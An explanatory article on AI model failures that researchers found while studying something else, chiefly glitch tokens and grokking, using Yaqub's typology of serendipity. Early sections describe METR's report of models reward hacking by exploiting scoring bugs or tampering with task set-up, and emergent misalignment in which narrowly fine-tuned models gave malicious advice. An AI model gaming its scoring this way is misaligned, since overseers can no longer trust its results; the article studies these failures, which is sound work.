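# AI model failures discovered by researchers studying something else

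## What it means to find a failure while studying something else

Researchers found several of the best-known failures of AI models while studying something else. People sorting the vocabulary of a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text) found glitch tokens, fragments of text that make the model behave erratically. Researchers discovered grokking, a sudden rise in a model's accuracy long after it has memorised its examples, when somebody left a training run on too long. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it behave badly in many other ways, appeared in models built to test self-knowledge.

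A smaller case is similar. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sets models tasks and scores their work with a program. In the months before June 2025, some models obtained impossibly high scores. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that these models had exploited bugs in the scoring code or tampered with the set-up of the task instead of solving the problem. This behaviour, called reward hacking, was already familiar from simpler systems. METR had designed the tasks to measure ability, but the odd scores revealed that some models cheated, even though the same models could say, when asked, that users would not want them to.

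### How a model learns

Before a language model processes text, a separate program cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The developers choose the vocabulary of possible tokens before training the model. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers, often thousands of them. Each embedding gives the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions, so anyone with access to the model can calculate the distance between two tokens. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to end up near each other. The numbers typically start out random and become useful only through training, so the embedding of a token that hardly ever occurs in the training text may carry almost no information.

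Training sets these numbers together with the model's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between the units of its neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the model makes a mistake, so that the model does better. During pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model goes through billions or trillions of examples. Developers don't write rules for it to follow, so they have no list of what it has learned and have to find out by trying it.

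The simplest way to check whether a model has memorised its training examples or learned a general rule is to test it on held-out data, examples that the developers keep out of training. A model trained on half the entries of an addition table may get them all right either because it has stored each one or because it has learned to add. Developers can tell which by testing it on the other half. High accuracy on the training examples with low accuracy on held-out ones is the usual sign of memorisation.

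After pre-training, developers refine the model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as radiological images or, in the case of emergent misalignment, insecure code. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards whatever scored well. Developers choose the score as a stand-in for what they want, but a model can score well without doing what they intended, as happened in METR's tasks.

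Misalignment is behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers or users intend. A model that can write secure code but inserts a flaw without telling the user is misaligned, whereas one that writes insecure code because it lacks the skill to do better is not. The word "emergent" in "emergent misalignment" refers to the spread of the behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models only on insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming.

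### What a directed test can find

A directed test checks for a failure that someone has already imagined. A developer worried about dangerous instructions can put a thousand dangerous requests to a model, measure how often it refuses, and repeat the test on the next model or to check a repair. But even a perfect result gives no information about failures outside those requests. General-purpose chatbots operate in what Bengio and colleagues call "open-ended domains", settings with so many possible situations that developers cannot anticipate and test every use.

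Automation makes the search much wider but doesn't quite remove the limit, because someone still has to describe the failure to look for. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) presents a tool called SURF, which starts from a description of a failure in ordinary language, such as "unwarranted rebuttals". It then tries combinations of prompt features and concentrates on those that reliably produce the failure. It can find instances that no person would have thought of. Even so, according to the same paper, companies usually discover the full range of their models' failures only after release, because users do such varied things.

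Another approach is to compare two versions of a model and look for what has changed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) includes such a comparison for unlearning, a procedure meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. Some of the differences were ones a careful tester might have guessed, such as more false statements and more self-contradiction. But the altered model also digressed into legal gossip and K-pop, and it produced a threatening quotation that was absent from the other model's answers, which a tester would have been unlikely to anticipate. The method does not require anyone to name the failure beforehand, though it covers only the prompts that go into the comparison.

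A 2004 review in American Scientist describes an old paradox about discovery. People who know exactly what they are looking for can hardly be said to discover it, while people with no idea what they are looking for cannot know when they have found it. Accidental discoveries fall between these extremes, because the researchers were not looking for the thing but knew enough to see that it was odd.

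### Yaqub's types and mechanisms

Finding one thing while looking for another is called serendipity, a word the English writer Horace Walpole coined in 1754 from a tale about three princes who kept finding things they weren't looking for. The word covers many kinds of events, which Ohid Yaqub, a science policy researcher at the University of Sussex, tried to separate in *Serendipity* (2018). He spent six months in the archive of the sociologist Robert K. Merton and compiled 118 examples, eight of which he later dropped because they were only simultaneous discoveries. He sorted the rest by whether the researchers had a defined problem in mind and by what sort of problem the discovery solved.

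| Type | The search | What the discovery solved | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walpolian | Aimed at a defined problem | A different problem | In 1897 Buchner was trying to extract proteins from bacteria and found that yeast extract without living cells still ferments sugar |
| Mertonian | Aimed at a defined problem | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Goodyear, after a decade of trying to make rubber withstand heat, accidentally let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
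| Bushian | No particular problem | A problem that already existed | In 1879 Fahlberg, studying the general properties of sugar, noticed a sweet taste on his hands, which came from saccharin |
| Stephanian | No particular problem | A problem that came up later | In 1903 Benedictus dropped a flask whose fragments held together, and later saw a use for it as safety glass in cars |

Besides Walpole and Merton, the namesakes are Vannevar Bush, who planned American science policy after the Second World War, and the economist Paula Stephan, who wrote about answers to questions nobody has asked yet.

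The types describe what happened, and Yaqub proposes four mechanisms to explain how. Serendipity is theory-led when a theory makes an observation stand out. Judah Folkman had reasoned that tumours need new blood vessels to grow, so when a stray fungus stopped blood-vessel cells from growing in a dish, his team saw how it might be useful. Serendipity is observer-led when only someone with particular tools or habits is likely to notice something. Robin Warren, a pathologist used to examining tissue systematically, kept seeing bacteria in stomach samples that specialists believed to be free of them. Error-borne serendipity comes from a mistake in the procedure. Warren's colleague Barry Marshall had failed for months to grow those bacteria because the laboratory threw its plates away after 48 hours. He succeeded when somebody left the plates in the incubator for five days over an Easter weekend.

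The last mechanism, network-emergent serendipity, depends on other people. Peter Agre was trying to isolate a blood-group protein when a second protein kept appearing in his tests. He first took it for a contaminant, but it then showed up in all types of cells. A former professor of his suggested, correctly, that it might be a channel through the cell membrane.

In principle, a discovery belongs to only one type, but it can involve several mechanisms. Yaqub thinks that each mechanism is to some degree necessary and that none is likely to be enough alone. The discovery of the stomach bacteria, for example, depended on both Warren's observation and the long weekend. A quick statistical check found no evidence that particular mechanisms go with particular types (p = 0.28), but this result is weak evidence because Yaqub required only that his anecdotes be plausible and did not verify them. The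 scheme provides useful terms for describing discoveries, but it does not measure how science works.

Yaqub's classification also needs some adjusting before it fits the discovery of failures. He has beneficial discoveries in mind and classifies them by the problem they solve, but finding that a model misbehaves identifies a problem without solving it. The distinction between targeted and untargeted searches still applies. The other distinction becomes whether the anomaly bore on the question the researchers were asking, on some other question, or on one that nobody had yet thought to ask. An accidental discovery in the strict sense is then Walpolian, because the researchers had a question and found the answer to a different one. Goodyear's case falls outside this definition, and aimless tinkering is a borderline case.

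### Four questions for each case

Ross, Copeland and Firestein (2024), in *Serendipity in Scientific Research*, use the example of the astronomer Jocelyn Bell, who discovered pulsars after noticing an unexplained mark in a radio telescope's output. They say the discovery needed three things: an accidental observation, someone deciding it was worth noting, and someone with the expertise and contacts to build on it. Bell saw the mark several times before she investigated it, so describing only the lucky moment leaves most of the discovery unexplained.

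For a failure in an AI model, it helps to ask what the researchers were trying to learn, which instrument or habit exposed the anomaly, why they did not dismiss it, and which test would have caught it. The last question doesn't apply to Bell's discovery, because nobody had a duty to test for pulsars. Companies that release AI models do test them for failures, so it matters whether the missing test would have been obvious and easy to run, or whether nobody could have written it before the discovery.

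METR, for example, was trying to measure how capable models were when its scoring program produced numbers too good to be true. If the scores had only been high, METR could easily have dismissed them, since capable models should score high, but impossible scores had to be explained. Anyone who knew about reward hacking could have thought to plant a bug in the scoring code and count how often a model exploited it, and that test would have been simple to build.

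The hardest thing to establish is usually why people did not dismiss an anomaly. Laboratories produce odd results constantly, and most of them are mistakes. Ross and colleagues suggest that a failed experiment ends a line of work while a serendipitous one starts it, but they add that this distinction is unstable, because a surprise has to be close enough to what the observer knows to provoke curiosity. Agre's protein, for example, looked like a contaminant until it had turned up in too many places for that to be likely.

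The recorded cases are also a biased sample because, as Ross and colleagues point out, people tell such stories only when they end well. The figures they collect for how often serendipity plays a part in research range from 8.3% of scientists' accounts of their own highly cited papers, through 17% in a survey of more than 3,000 researchers, to 33% elsewhere. None of these figures can include anomalies that someone saw and dismissed. AI research must have the same bias. Jan Betley, who first noticed emergent misalignment, wonders in *Finding Emergent Misalignment* whether other people have come very close to something interesting and missed it.

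### Where the definition blurs

Some discoveries are further than others from what the researchers set out to study. Betley's team was studying whether models can report on their own behaviour, mainly as a way to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a model into a different mode. The team meant to ask a model about the code it wrote. Asking about its agreement with human values was off topic, but not really a question from another field, since the project was already AI safety research. Merton wrote in his private notes that there are "degrees of serendipity", and Yaqub's examples support this. Fahlberg had a broad remit to study sugar, but a sugar import company had set up the programme, so an artificial sweetener seems less remote from the programme's purpose.

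Whether a discovery counts as accidental can also depend on the period considered. Yaqub notes that Goodyear's discovery at the stove looks like untargeted luck on its own, but becomes part of a targeted search when the previous ten years are included. Similarly, METR's tasks measured ability, but the organisation's wider purpose is to assess the risks of AI, which include models that cheat. This matters because people who already worry about misaligned models are more likely to recognise one, so their accidental discoveries are weaker evidence that such failures come to light regardless of who is looking.

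Some of these cases are also clearer failures than others. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended, with incorrect or harmful results. Glitch tokens fit that definition easily. Emergent misalignment fits less well, because the researchers had deliberately trained the model to do one bad thing and were surprised only by the others. Grokking barely fits, because the model ends up answering more held-out examples correctly than before. The failure was in the researchers' expectation that a model which had only memorised its examples would stay that way, and in the assumption that a test at the usual stopping point shows what further training would produce.

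## Glitch tokens, found while sorting a model's vocabulary

Around the start of 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were trying to build a program that would find a prompt to make a language model produce a chosen output. Both were taking part in SERI-MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. They explain in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023) that such a program could show what a model has learned and generate inputs that make it go wrong. So they were interested in failures, but they expected to find them with the finished program.

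Rumbelow and Watkins took the idea from research on image classifiers. To see what a classifier has learned about goldfish, researchers start from random pixels and adjust them step by step to raise the "goldfish" score. If the resulting picture shows only water, the classifier has learned to recognise the places where goldfish live. Tokens can't be adjusted in small steps as pixels can, because the vocabulary has nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog", so Rumbelow and Watkins adjusted embeddings instead. Most points in embedding space belong to no token, so the program also had to keep its solutions close to the embeddings of real tokens.

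This kind of search works only if related tokens lie near each other, so the researchers checked whether they do by sorting the vocabulary into clusters.

### Clusters and their centres

Their method, k-means, divides points into a chosen number of groups, k. It starts with k provisional centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until no point changes group.

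Suppose that each embedding had only two numbers, and that six tokens lay at these positions: "cat" (1, 1), "dog" (1, 4), "horse" (4, 1), "Monday" (8, 6), "Tuesday" (10, 6) and "Friday" (6, 9). To sort them into two groups, k-means might start with the positions of "cat" and "dog" as its centres. "Horse" is nearer to "cat", and all three weekdays are nearer to "dog", so the first grouping wrongly puts "dog" with the weekdays. Each centre then moves to the average of its group, which is (2.5, 1) for "cat" and "horse" and (6.25, 6.25) for "dog" and the weekdays. "Dog" is now nearer to the first centre, so it changes group. The centres move again, to (2, 2) for the animals and (8, 7) for the weekdays, and the groups stop changing. The token nearest the animals' centre is "cat", and the one nearest the weekdays' centre is "Monday".

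Rumbelow and Watkins clustered the tokens in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models, and many of the clusters had a recognisable theme. Different random starting centres produced much the same clusters. To identify each cluster's theme, they looked up the token nearest its centre, expecting something like "cat" for the animals. Instead, the same handful of odd strings, unrelated to the clusters, kept appearing in run after run. Among them were " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint" (a leading space is part of the token), along with some control characters. Stranger still, these tokens rarely belonged to the cluster whose centre they were nearest to.

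They first hypothesized, wrongly, that these were the tokens whose embeddings had the smallest norm, which is the distance from the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero. They then hypothesized that the tokens lay near the centroid of the vocabulary, the average of all 50,257 embeddings. The centroid can be far from the origin. In the example above, "cat" is nearest the origin, but "Monday" is nearest the centroid of all six tokens, (5, 4.5).

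The second hypothesis held for many of the strange tokens, but not in every model. Rumbelow and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023) that tokens in GPT-J, an independent open model that uses GPT-2's vocabulary, lie on average 1.00 from the centroid, while " SolidGoldMagikarp" lies only 0.063 from it. The strange tokens were also near the centroid in the smallest version of GPT-2. But in GPT2-xl, the largest version, they were among the tokens farthest from the centroid, and the nearest were ordinary words such as "It" and "That".

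One token can be nearest to the centres of many unrelated clusters partly because embeddings have so many dimensions. An embedding in the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers. If a token differs from the centre of its own cluster by 0.1 in each of them, it is 0.1 × √768, or about 2.8, away from that centre. Averaging cancels much of this variation, so the centres of clusters tend to lie closer to the middle of the cloud than individual tokens do. A token near the middle can then be closer to many of the centres than their own members are. A reader of the second post pointed out that this is a known effect called hubness.

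### From odd geometry to odd behaviour

A guess about geometry had been wrong, but nothing else had failed yet. Rumbelow and Watkins could have filtered out the odd strings and finished the prompt generator. Instead, they searched the web for the strings, found little, and asked ChatGPT what they were. ChatGPT treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute".

They then wrote twelve versions of a request to repeat a string. They ran most of these on davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, because ChatGPT was changing daily and they couldn't control its settings. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0. At 0 the model should always pick the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always give the same answer.

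With the strange tokens, the same request often produced different answers, such as an insult on one run and a plea of not understanding on the next. The researchers guessed that several continuations had almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors decided between them. For " DevOnline" the model gave "dog", and for "StreamerBot" it gave "You're a jerk." The token " guiActiveUn" led to "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. When asked to repeat " petertodd", the model spelled out, with hyphens between the letters, that nothing is fair in this world of madness. Roughly 15% of many thousands of answers contained "newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" that the model could repeat without trouble when asked directly.

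ChatGPT's errors were plainer. It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " Smartstocks" as "Followers". A couple of weeks later it repeated " Smartstocks" as "406", and later still it stopped after the opening quotation mark.

The anomalous strings caused failures because each reached the model as one token that it had hardly ever processed, not because their spelling was unfamiliar. When journalists tried the strings for Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* (2023), ChatGPT had no difficulty with "TheNitroFan", which differs from the troublesome username by two letters. Rumbelow and Watkins also tested three open models, giving each one three examples of a repeated string and then a new string to repeat. GPT-J correctly repeated all 100 ordinary English words and all 100 nonsense strings, but only 17 of 85 anomalous tokens. The smallest GPT-2 repeated 18 of the 85,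 and GPT2-xl repeated 43. Nonsense strings are easier because the tokenizer, the program that cuts up the text, divides them into short, familiar tokens.

### Testing all 50,257 tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins next tried to find every token of this kind. They asked davinci-instruct-beta, at temperature 0, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. A pattern-matching script removed the tokens the model had repeated correctly, ignoring differences such as capitalization, and left a few thousand candidates. They then asked ChatGPT to copy these in lists of 50 and compared its copies with the originals, which left 374 problematic tokens, or about 0.7% of the vocabulary.

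They classed about 133 of the 374 as "truly weird" and 241 as "merely confused". The confused ones are mostly pieces of familiar words that rarely appear on their own. ChatGPT turned "bsite" into "website", "ignty" into "sovereignty" and "ysics" into "physics". It could produce such pieces in other contexts but tended not to output them in isolation. They classed a token as truly weird if it made ChatGPT stall or invent something, or if it drew a sinister, insulting or bizarre reply from GPT-3.

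The count is approximate. Rumbelow and Watkins describe their search as rather ad hoc and their definition of "truly weird" as fuzzy, and they later added several tokens, bringing the list to 141. They also kept only tokens that caused problems in both models, which would have excluded any that affected just one.

On 14 February 2023 they added a note that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, though the older GPT-3 model still behaved strangely. In June 2023 GPT-4 was still turning " davidjl" into "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL", according to Simon Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (2023).

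The sorting exposed the failure because it treated rarely used vocabulary entries the same as common ones. Ordinary test questions contain almost none of the rare ones, so a model could do well on thousands of questions without showing the problem. The discovery was observer-led in Yaqub's terms, because it depended on someone reading lists of raw tokens and noticing that some looked out of place.

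### Where the strings came from

GPT-2's vocabulary comes from a procedure called byte-pair encoding, or BPE. It starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a collection of text. It merges that pair into a new unit, adds it to the vocabulary, and repeats the process until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers want. For example, "t" and "h" might merge into "th", and then "th" and "e" into "the". Because BPE chooses pairs only by how often they occur, a string that one person has posted a hundred thousand times can become a token as easily as a common word.

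Several of the strange tokens came about this way. Watkins discovered that " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", " davidjl" and others were usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum where members count upwards together, one number per post. According to Willison, the user davidjl123 had posted there 163,477 times. Other tokens look like fragments of online shop software or computer game log files. "TPPStreamerBot" seems to have been an automated account that posted updates about a game of Pokémon played by a crowd.

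BPE also leaves tokens in the vocabulary that are almost never used. In GPT-2's vocabulary, " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is number 42,090. The tokenizer uses the longer token wherever the username appears, so the shorter one is rarely needed. It stays in the vocabulary because BPE never deletes a unit after merging it.

A useless token causes trouble only if the model never learns what it stands for, which can happen when developers build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. Rumbelow told Vice that the tokenizer's text was probably quite raw, full of Reddit threads and the hidden parts of websites, while the training text was much more selective. The model would then have a token for a username that never appeared in its training text. She added that this didn't fully explain how weird the results were.

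### What training does to a token it never meets

A model needs two vectors, or lists of numbers, for each token. The input embedding represents the token when it appears in the text the model is reading. The output embedding determines how highly the model scores the token as a candidate for what comes next.

A token's input embedding is used only when the token is in the text. If the token never appears during training, its embedding never affects the model's errors, so it keeps its random starting values unless the developers use weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every step. If each step multiplied an unused embedding by 0.99999, less than 1% of its original length would remain after 500,000 steps. Either way, when the token later appears in a prompt, the model receives a vector it has never learned to handle.

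Output embeddings have a different history, because they all take part in every prediction. The model condenses the text so far into a vector *h* and scores each token *t* by the dot product *h · u*, where *u* is the token's output embedding. (To get a dot product, multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results.) It then converts the scores into probabilities. After each prediction, a simple version of training changes the output embedding of *t* by

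−η (*p* − *y*) *h*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to *t*, *y* is 1 if *t* really came next and 0 if it didn't, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. For a token that never occurs, *y* is always 0. Every step therefore pushes its output embedding a little away from *h*. All the unseen tokens receive much the same pushes, so they end up pointing in much the same direction, and the model becomes very unlikely to produce any of them.

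Some models use a single vector for both jobs, which is called tying the embeddings. GPT-2 does this, which saves 50,257 × 768 numbers, or nearly 39 million, in its smallest version. The two jobs are not naturally suited to sharing a vector, because a model that scored each candidate by its resemblance to the last token would favour repeating that token. As Mukherjee points out in *Why not tie embeddings?*, most tokens are not followed by a copy of themselves. When the embeddings are tied, an unseen token's vector is trained only on the output side, where the model learns not to predict that token. If the token then appears in a prompt, the model reads that same vector as input.

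The arrangement that Rumbelow and Watkins saw in GPT-2 may therefore largely reflect the pressure against predicting these tokens. If so, it may reveal little about GPT-3, which gave the most bizarre answers. GPT-3 reportedly has untied embeddings, and Rumbelow and Watkins had no way to inspect them. This is a good objection for GPT-2, but it doesn't account for the whole pattern. GPT-J also has untied embeddings, and its strange tokens lie very close to the centroid. They could have got there more simply, if unused input embeddings stay near zero and the average of the vocabulary is also near zero. Tying also doesn't explain why the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2, which both use it, show opposite patterns.

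The position of an output embedding can also make a token impossible for the model to output. If one embedding lies exactly halfway between two others, its score is always the average of theirs, so it can never be higher than both. Similarly, some other token always scores higher than a token in the interior of the cloud, whatever *h* is, so the model will never choose the interior token at temperature 0. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp* (2023) tested this by drawing 3 million random directions in GPT-J's embedding space and recording which token scored highest in each. Of the 50,257 tokens, 510 never came first, including 85 of the 133 weird ones. In a control with random embeddings, every token came first at least 16 times.

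The match was far from perfect. Forty-eight weird tokens came first at least once, but many of the 510 were ordinary digits, letters and punctuation marks. The argument also uses a formula for models with tied embeddings, which applies to GPT-J only if the vectors in the test were output embeddings. The post does not establish that they were.

A similar study of GPT-2, *A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp-like tokens* (2023), separates tokens that no internal state could produce from tokens that the model could produce only from an internal state pointing slightly away from them. Its author has since reported a bug and expects the first group to be smaller than it appears in the post. Both studies address why a model can't output certain tokens, but neither explains why it would output "You are a banana" instead.

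### Searching on purpose

In 2024, Sander Land and Max Bartolo of the AI company Cohere turned the accidental discovery of glitch tokens into a routine check. Their paper, *Fishing for Magikarp*, calls these tokens "under-trained", after their cause, and describes a three-step method for finding them.

The researchers first examine the tokenizer alone. They turn each token into text, split that text into tokens again, and check whether the same token comes back. If it doesn't, no ordinary text can produce that token. They set these tokens aside, along with fragments of characters that aren't valid text on their own.

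Next they rank the remaining tokens by a number calculated from the embeddings. For models with untied embeddings, this number is the norm of the input embedding, because weight decay drives unused embeddings towards zero. It is the property that Rumbelow and Watkins had tried first and given up. For models with tied embeddings, Land and Bartolo start from tokens that they know to be unused, such as placeholders that developers have reserved for later. They average the output embeddings of these tokens to get a reference vector *r*, and measure how far each token's embedding *u* points away from it by the cosine distance

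1 − (*u · r*) / (|*u*| |*r*|)

This distance is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Training has pushed the vectors of all unseen tokens in similar ways, so a small distance from *r* suggests that a token is unseen.

In the last step, Land and Bartolo test how the model behaves on the 2% of tokens that look most suspicious. They put each token into repetitive prompts that would lead a model to give a normal token a high probability, and count it as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in all of them.

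The researchers could check the method on OLMo because its developers publish its training data. The rankings closely followed how often each token occurred in that data, for common tokens as well as rare ones. The behavioural test confirmed 191 glitch tokens when run on 49,575 tokens, nearly the whole vocabulary. Testing only the most suspicious 2% confirmed 175, more than nine in ten of them.

Their results for different models also provide the best evidence about the cause, because several models share a vocabulary but not their training data.

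| Model | Source of its vocabulary | Confirmed / tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's own | 67 / 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 / 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own, built from the model's training data | 10 / 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX, slightly modified | 178 / 993 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4's, extended | 556 / 2,540 |

GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same data for the tokenizer and the model, has very few under-trained tokens. OLMo uses the same vocabulary but was trained on other data, and it has many more. GPT-J and Phi-2 likewise have more under-trained tokens than GPT-2, whose vocabulary they use. " SolidGoldMagikarp" tests as under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, but not in GPT-2. The mismatch between tokenizer data and training data can't be the only factor, though, because Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 under-trained tokens in Gemma 2B and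 800 in Gemma 7B, which has the same vocabulary.

Researchers could trace some tokens in StarCoder2, a model for writing computer code, each to a single document. One long string of mock Latin came from a file showing how long a variable name can be in Java. Several Swiss German words came from a list of solutions to a word game.

Under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of each model's vocabulary. Researchers can't calculate the embedding measures for models with private weights, but they can still test those models by asking them to repeat tokens. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o also failed on under-trained tokens known from open models with the same vocabulary. GPT-4o's new vocabulary has new under-trained tokens, including phrases from Chinese lottery advertisements. Claude 2.1 failed on several tokens, but Claude 3, which probably has a different tokenizer, failed on none of them.

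Other groups developed detectors that rely on different signs. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) presents GlitchHunter, which looks for clusters of glitch tokens in embedding space, like those in which Rumbelow and Watkins first found them. *GlitchProber* (2024) examines the model's internal activity as it processes a token, then tries to correct that activity. *GlitchMiner* (2024) searches for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next, so it doesn't depend on where glitch tokens sit in embedding space.

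These studies also broadened the meaning of the term. According to the GlitchHunter paper, glitch tokens make up more than 2% of the tokens in three real-world datasets totaling over 700 million tokens. Tokens that common can hardly all have been nearly absent from the models' training data, so the category must include failures with other causes.

### Glitch tokens in newer models

Developers still use the procedure that produced GPT-2's vocabulary to build new vocabularies for their newer models. OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. The documentation, *gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025), described a BPE vocabulary of 201,088 tokens that extends the one in GPT-4o and o4-mini. Outsiders could therefore study the embeddings of gpt-oss to find tokens that might cause errors in OpenAI's closed models. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025) used this approach to test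 GPT-5. When asked to repeat an Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 returned a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam, an unrelated language.

The vocabulary also contains many phrases from Chinese gambling and pornographic websites. GPT-5 could translate some of them correctly, so the post concludes that they had appeared in its training data. Their embeddings had unusually large norms, whereas Land and Bartolo's method looks for small ones. A reader objected that many things affect an embedding's norm and that only controlled experiments could separate them. The objection seems right, and counts against any detector that relies on the norm alone. The translations are better evidence that the phrases were in the training data, because the model could hardly have produced them by chance.

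In *GlitchPatch*, the widest recent survey, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. Glitch tokens made up between 11.86% and 19.50% of each model's vocabulary. The survey found 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size.

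Land and Bartolo tested only the most suspicious 2% of tokens and set a much stricter standard for failure, so the gap doesn't mean that the problem grew fortyfold. Language models are also often poor at spelling and counting letters because they receive tokens, not letters, and they can fail these tests even on words that appeared many times in their training data. Tokens that failed only the counting test make up 15% to 29% of those that Tang and colleagues found. Even so, the wider category includes errors that matter to users. One model described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but described a game about building forts when the name was written as "fortawesome", which is a single token. On a sample of 2,000 glitch tokens per model, five models failed at least one of three practical tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. The tasks were answering a question about a name, copying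 text exactly and completing a name in computer code.

The evidence is weaker for the leading closed models of 2026. Tang and colleagues cite a forum complaint about GPT-6 repeating itself endlessly, which might have many causes. They also cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), which reports that the words "see the below", followed by a dash, could make Claude Opus 5 write what looked like another user's prompt. Those are common words, and the post suggests that the model was completing a prompt that seemed unfinished. Although this failure is also called a glitch, a search for under-trained tokens would not have found it.

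Rare tokens persist partly because a few tokens account for most of any text, so most others appear seldom and receive little training however large the collection is. *TIDE* (2026) calls this "gradient starvation" and argues that tying the embeddings doesn't fix it. *To See the Unseen* (2026) examined an extreme case, 99 tokens in Google's Gemma 3 that the developers had deliberately left unused, and found that their embeddings had collapsed together, making the tokens hard to tell apart. A model can still learn to use such tokens, but slowly. On a reasoning task, training runs with letters or adjectives as symbols reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps, while runs with the unused tokens needed about 5,000.

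*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found groups of ethically troubling words in the output weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B. It attributes them to text that appeared too often in the training data, the opposite of what causes a glitch token.

Some researchers are trying to keep rare tokens out of the vocabulary. *From Where Words Come* (2026) finds that 44% of the under-trained tokens it studied in StarCoder2 were variable names or parts of them, and proposes limiting how much any one large code collection can influence the vocabulary. *MinGram* (2026) tests a different way of building vocabularies. For comparison, it finds 172 tokens in a BPE vocabulary that appear at most 718 times in a large body of text. The rarest include " practition", with 24 occurrences, and "senal", with 22. In 2023, GPT-3 produced both fragments when Rumbelow and Watkins asked it to repeat other strings.

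For models already in use, Tang and colleagues propose a repair that changes the model's input, not the model. The simplest version would delete the merge that creates a glitch token, so that the tokenizer passes on the token's parts. In Qwen3.8-27B, this repaired 40.73% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.48% of the normal ones. Without "rastructure", for example, the tokenizer can no longer assemble "Infrastructure". Their own program keeps the vocabulary unchanged and replaces only the glitch token, using whichever combination of normal tokens works best in tests. It repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens across the ten models and broke none of the normal ones. However, the list of replacements fits only one version of one model, so developers have to rebuild it whenever they retrain.

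## Grokking, found when a training run was left on too long

Some time before January 2022, a team at OpenAI was training small neural networks to do modular arithmetic, in which numbers start again after reaching a fixed limit, called the modulus. Hours on a clock work this way, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The researchers gave each network part of the table of possible sums and tested it on the rest. The networks memorised the sums they were given and failed on the others. Researchers normally stop training at that point, but one run continued by mistake, and its network began to get the sums it had not been shown right.

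### Accounts of the accident

Alethea Power, who led the team, told the story at a conference in San Francisco in September 2022. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, Power said the team had been lucky, and that "by lucky, I mean forgetful". A team member had gone on vacation without stopping a training run. The network kept training, and the rest of the team saw from automatic tests that it had become accurate on unseen sums.

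MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* describes how researchers Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to find out how many examples of addition a model must see before it can add any two numbers. They accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours, and when they came back the models had learned to add. They then studied the effect with colleagues.

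The two accounts agree that someone forgot to stop the run, but they differ on who noticed the result. In Power's version the others learned of it from the automatic tests, while in the magazine's version Burda and Edwards found it themselves. Both could be partly true, since Burda or Edwards may have been the person on vacation. Neither article gives the date or settings of the run. *Training Neural Networks to Grok*, in Communications of the ACM, adds only that the team left a model training by accident. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) never mention an accident in *Grokking*, the scientific paper, and their most striking graph comes from a run they lengthened on purpose. The evidence for the accident is therefore what team members later told other people, which is enough to support the general story but not its details.

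The team had forgotten to stop the run, and they discovered grokking only because the program was still measuring accuracy on held-out data, which they tracked to learn when a network can do sums it hasn't seen. Accuracy on the training examples was already close to 100%, so that number alone would have shown little change over the extra days. Luck can't explain the result, because a network that guesses among 97 possible answers is right about 1% of the time, and this one reached nearly 100% over thousands of sums. A mistake in the set-up might have produced the result, but the team got the same effect with other tasks and other networks.

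In Yaqub's terms the discovery was error-borne, like that of the stomach bacteria left in an incubator over Easter. It is less clear whether it was accidental in the strict sense. If MIT Technology Review is right about the aim, the researchers wanted networks that could add and got one by mistake, much as Goodyear did with his stove. The case for calling it accidental is that they were studying how many examples a network needs, and the surprise was about how long it has to train.

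### The published experiment

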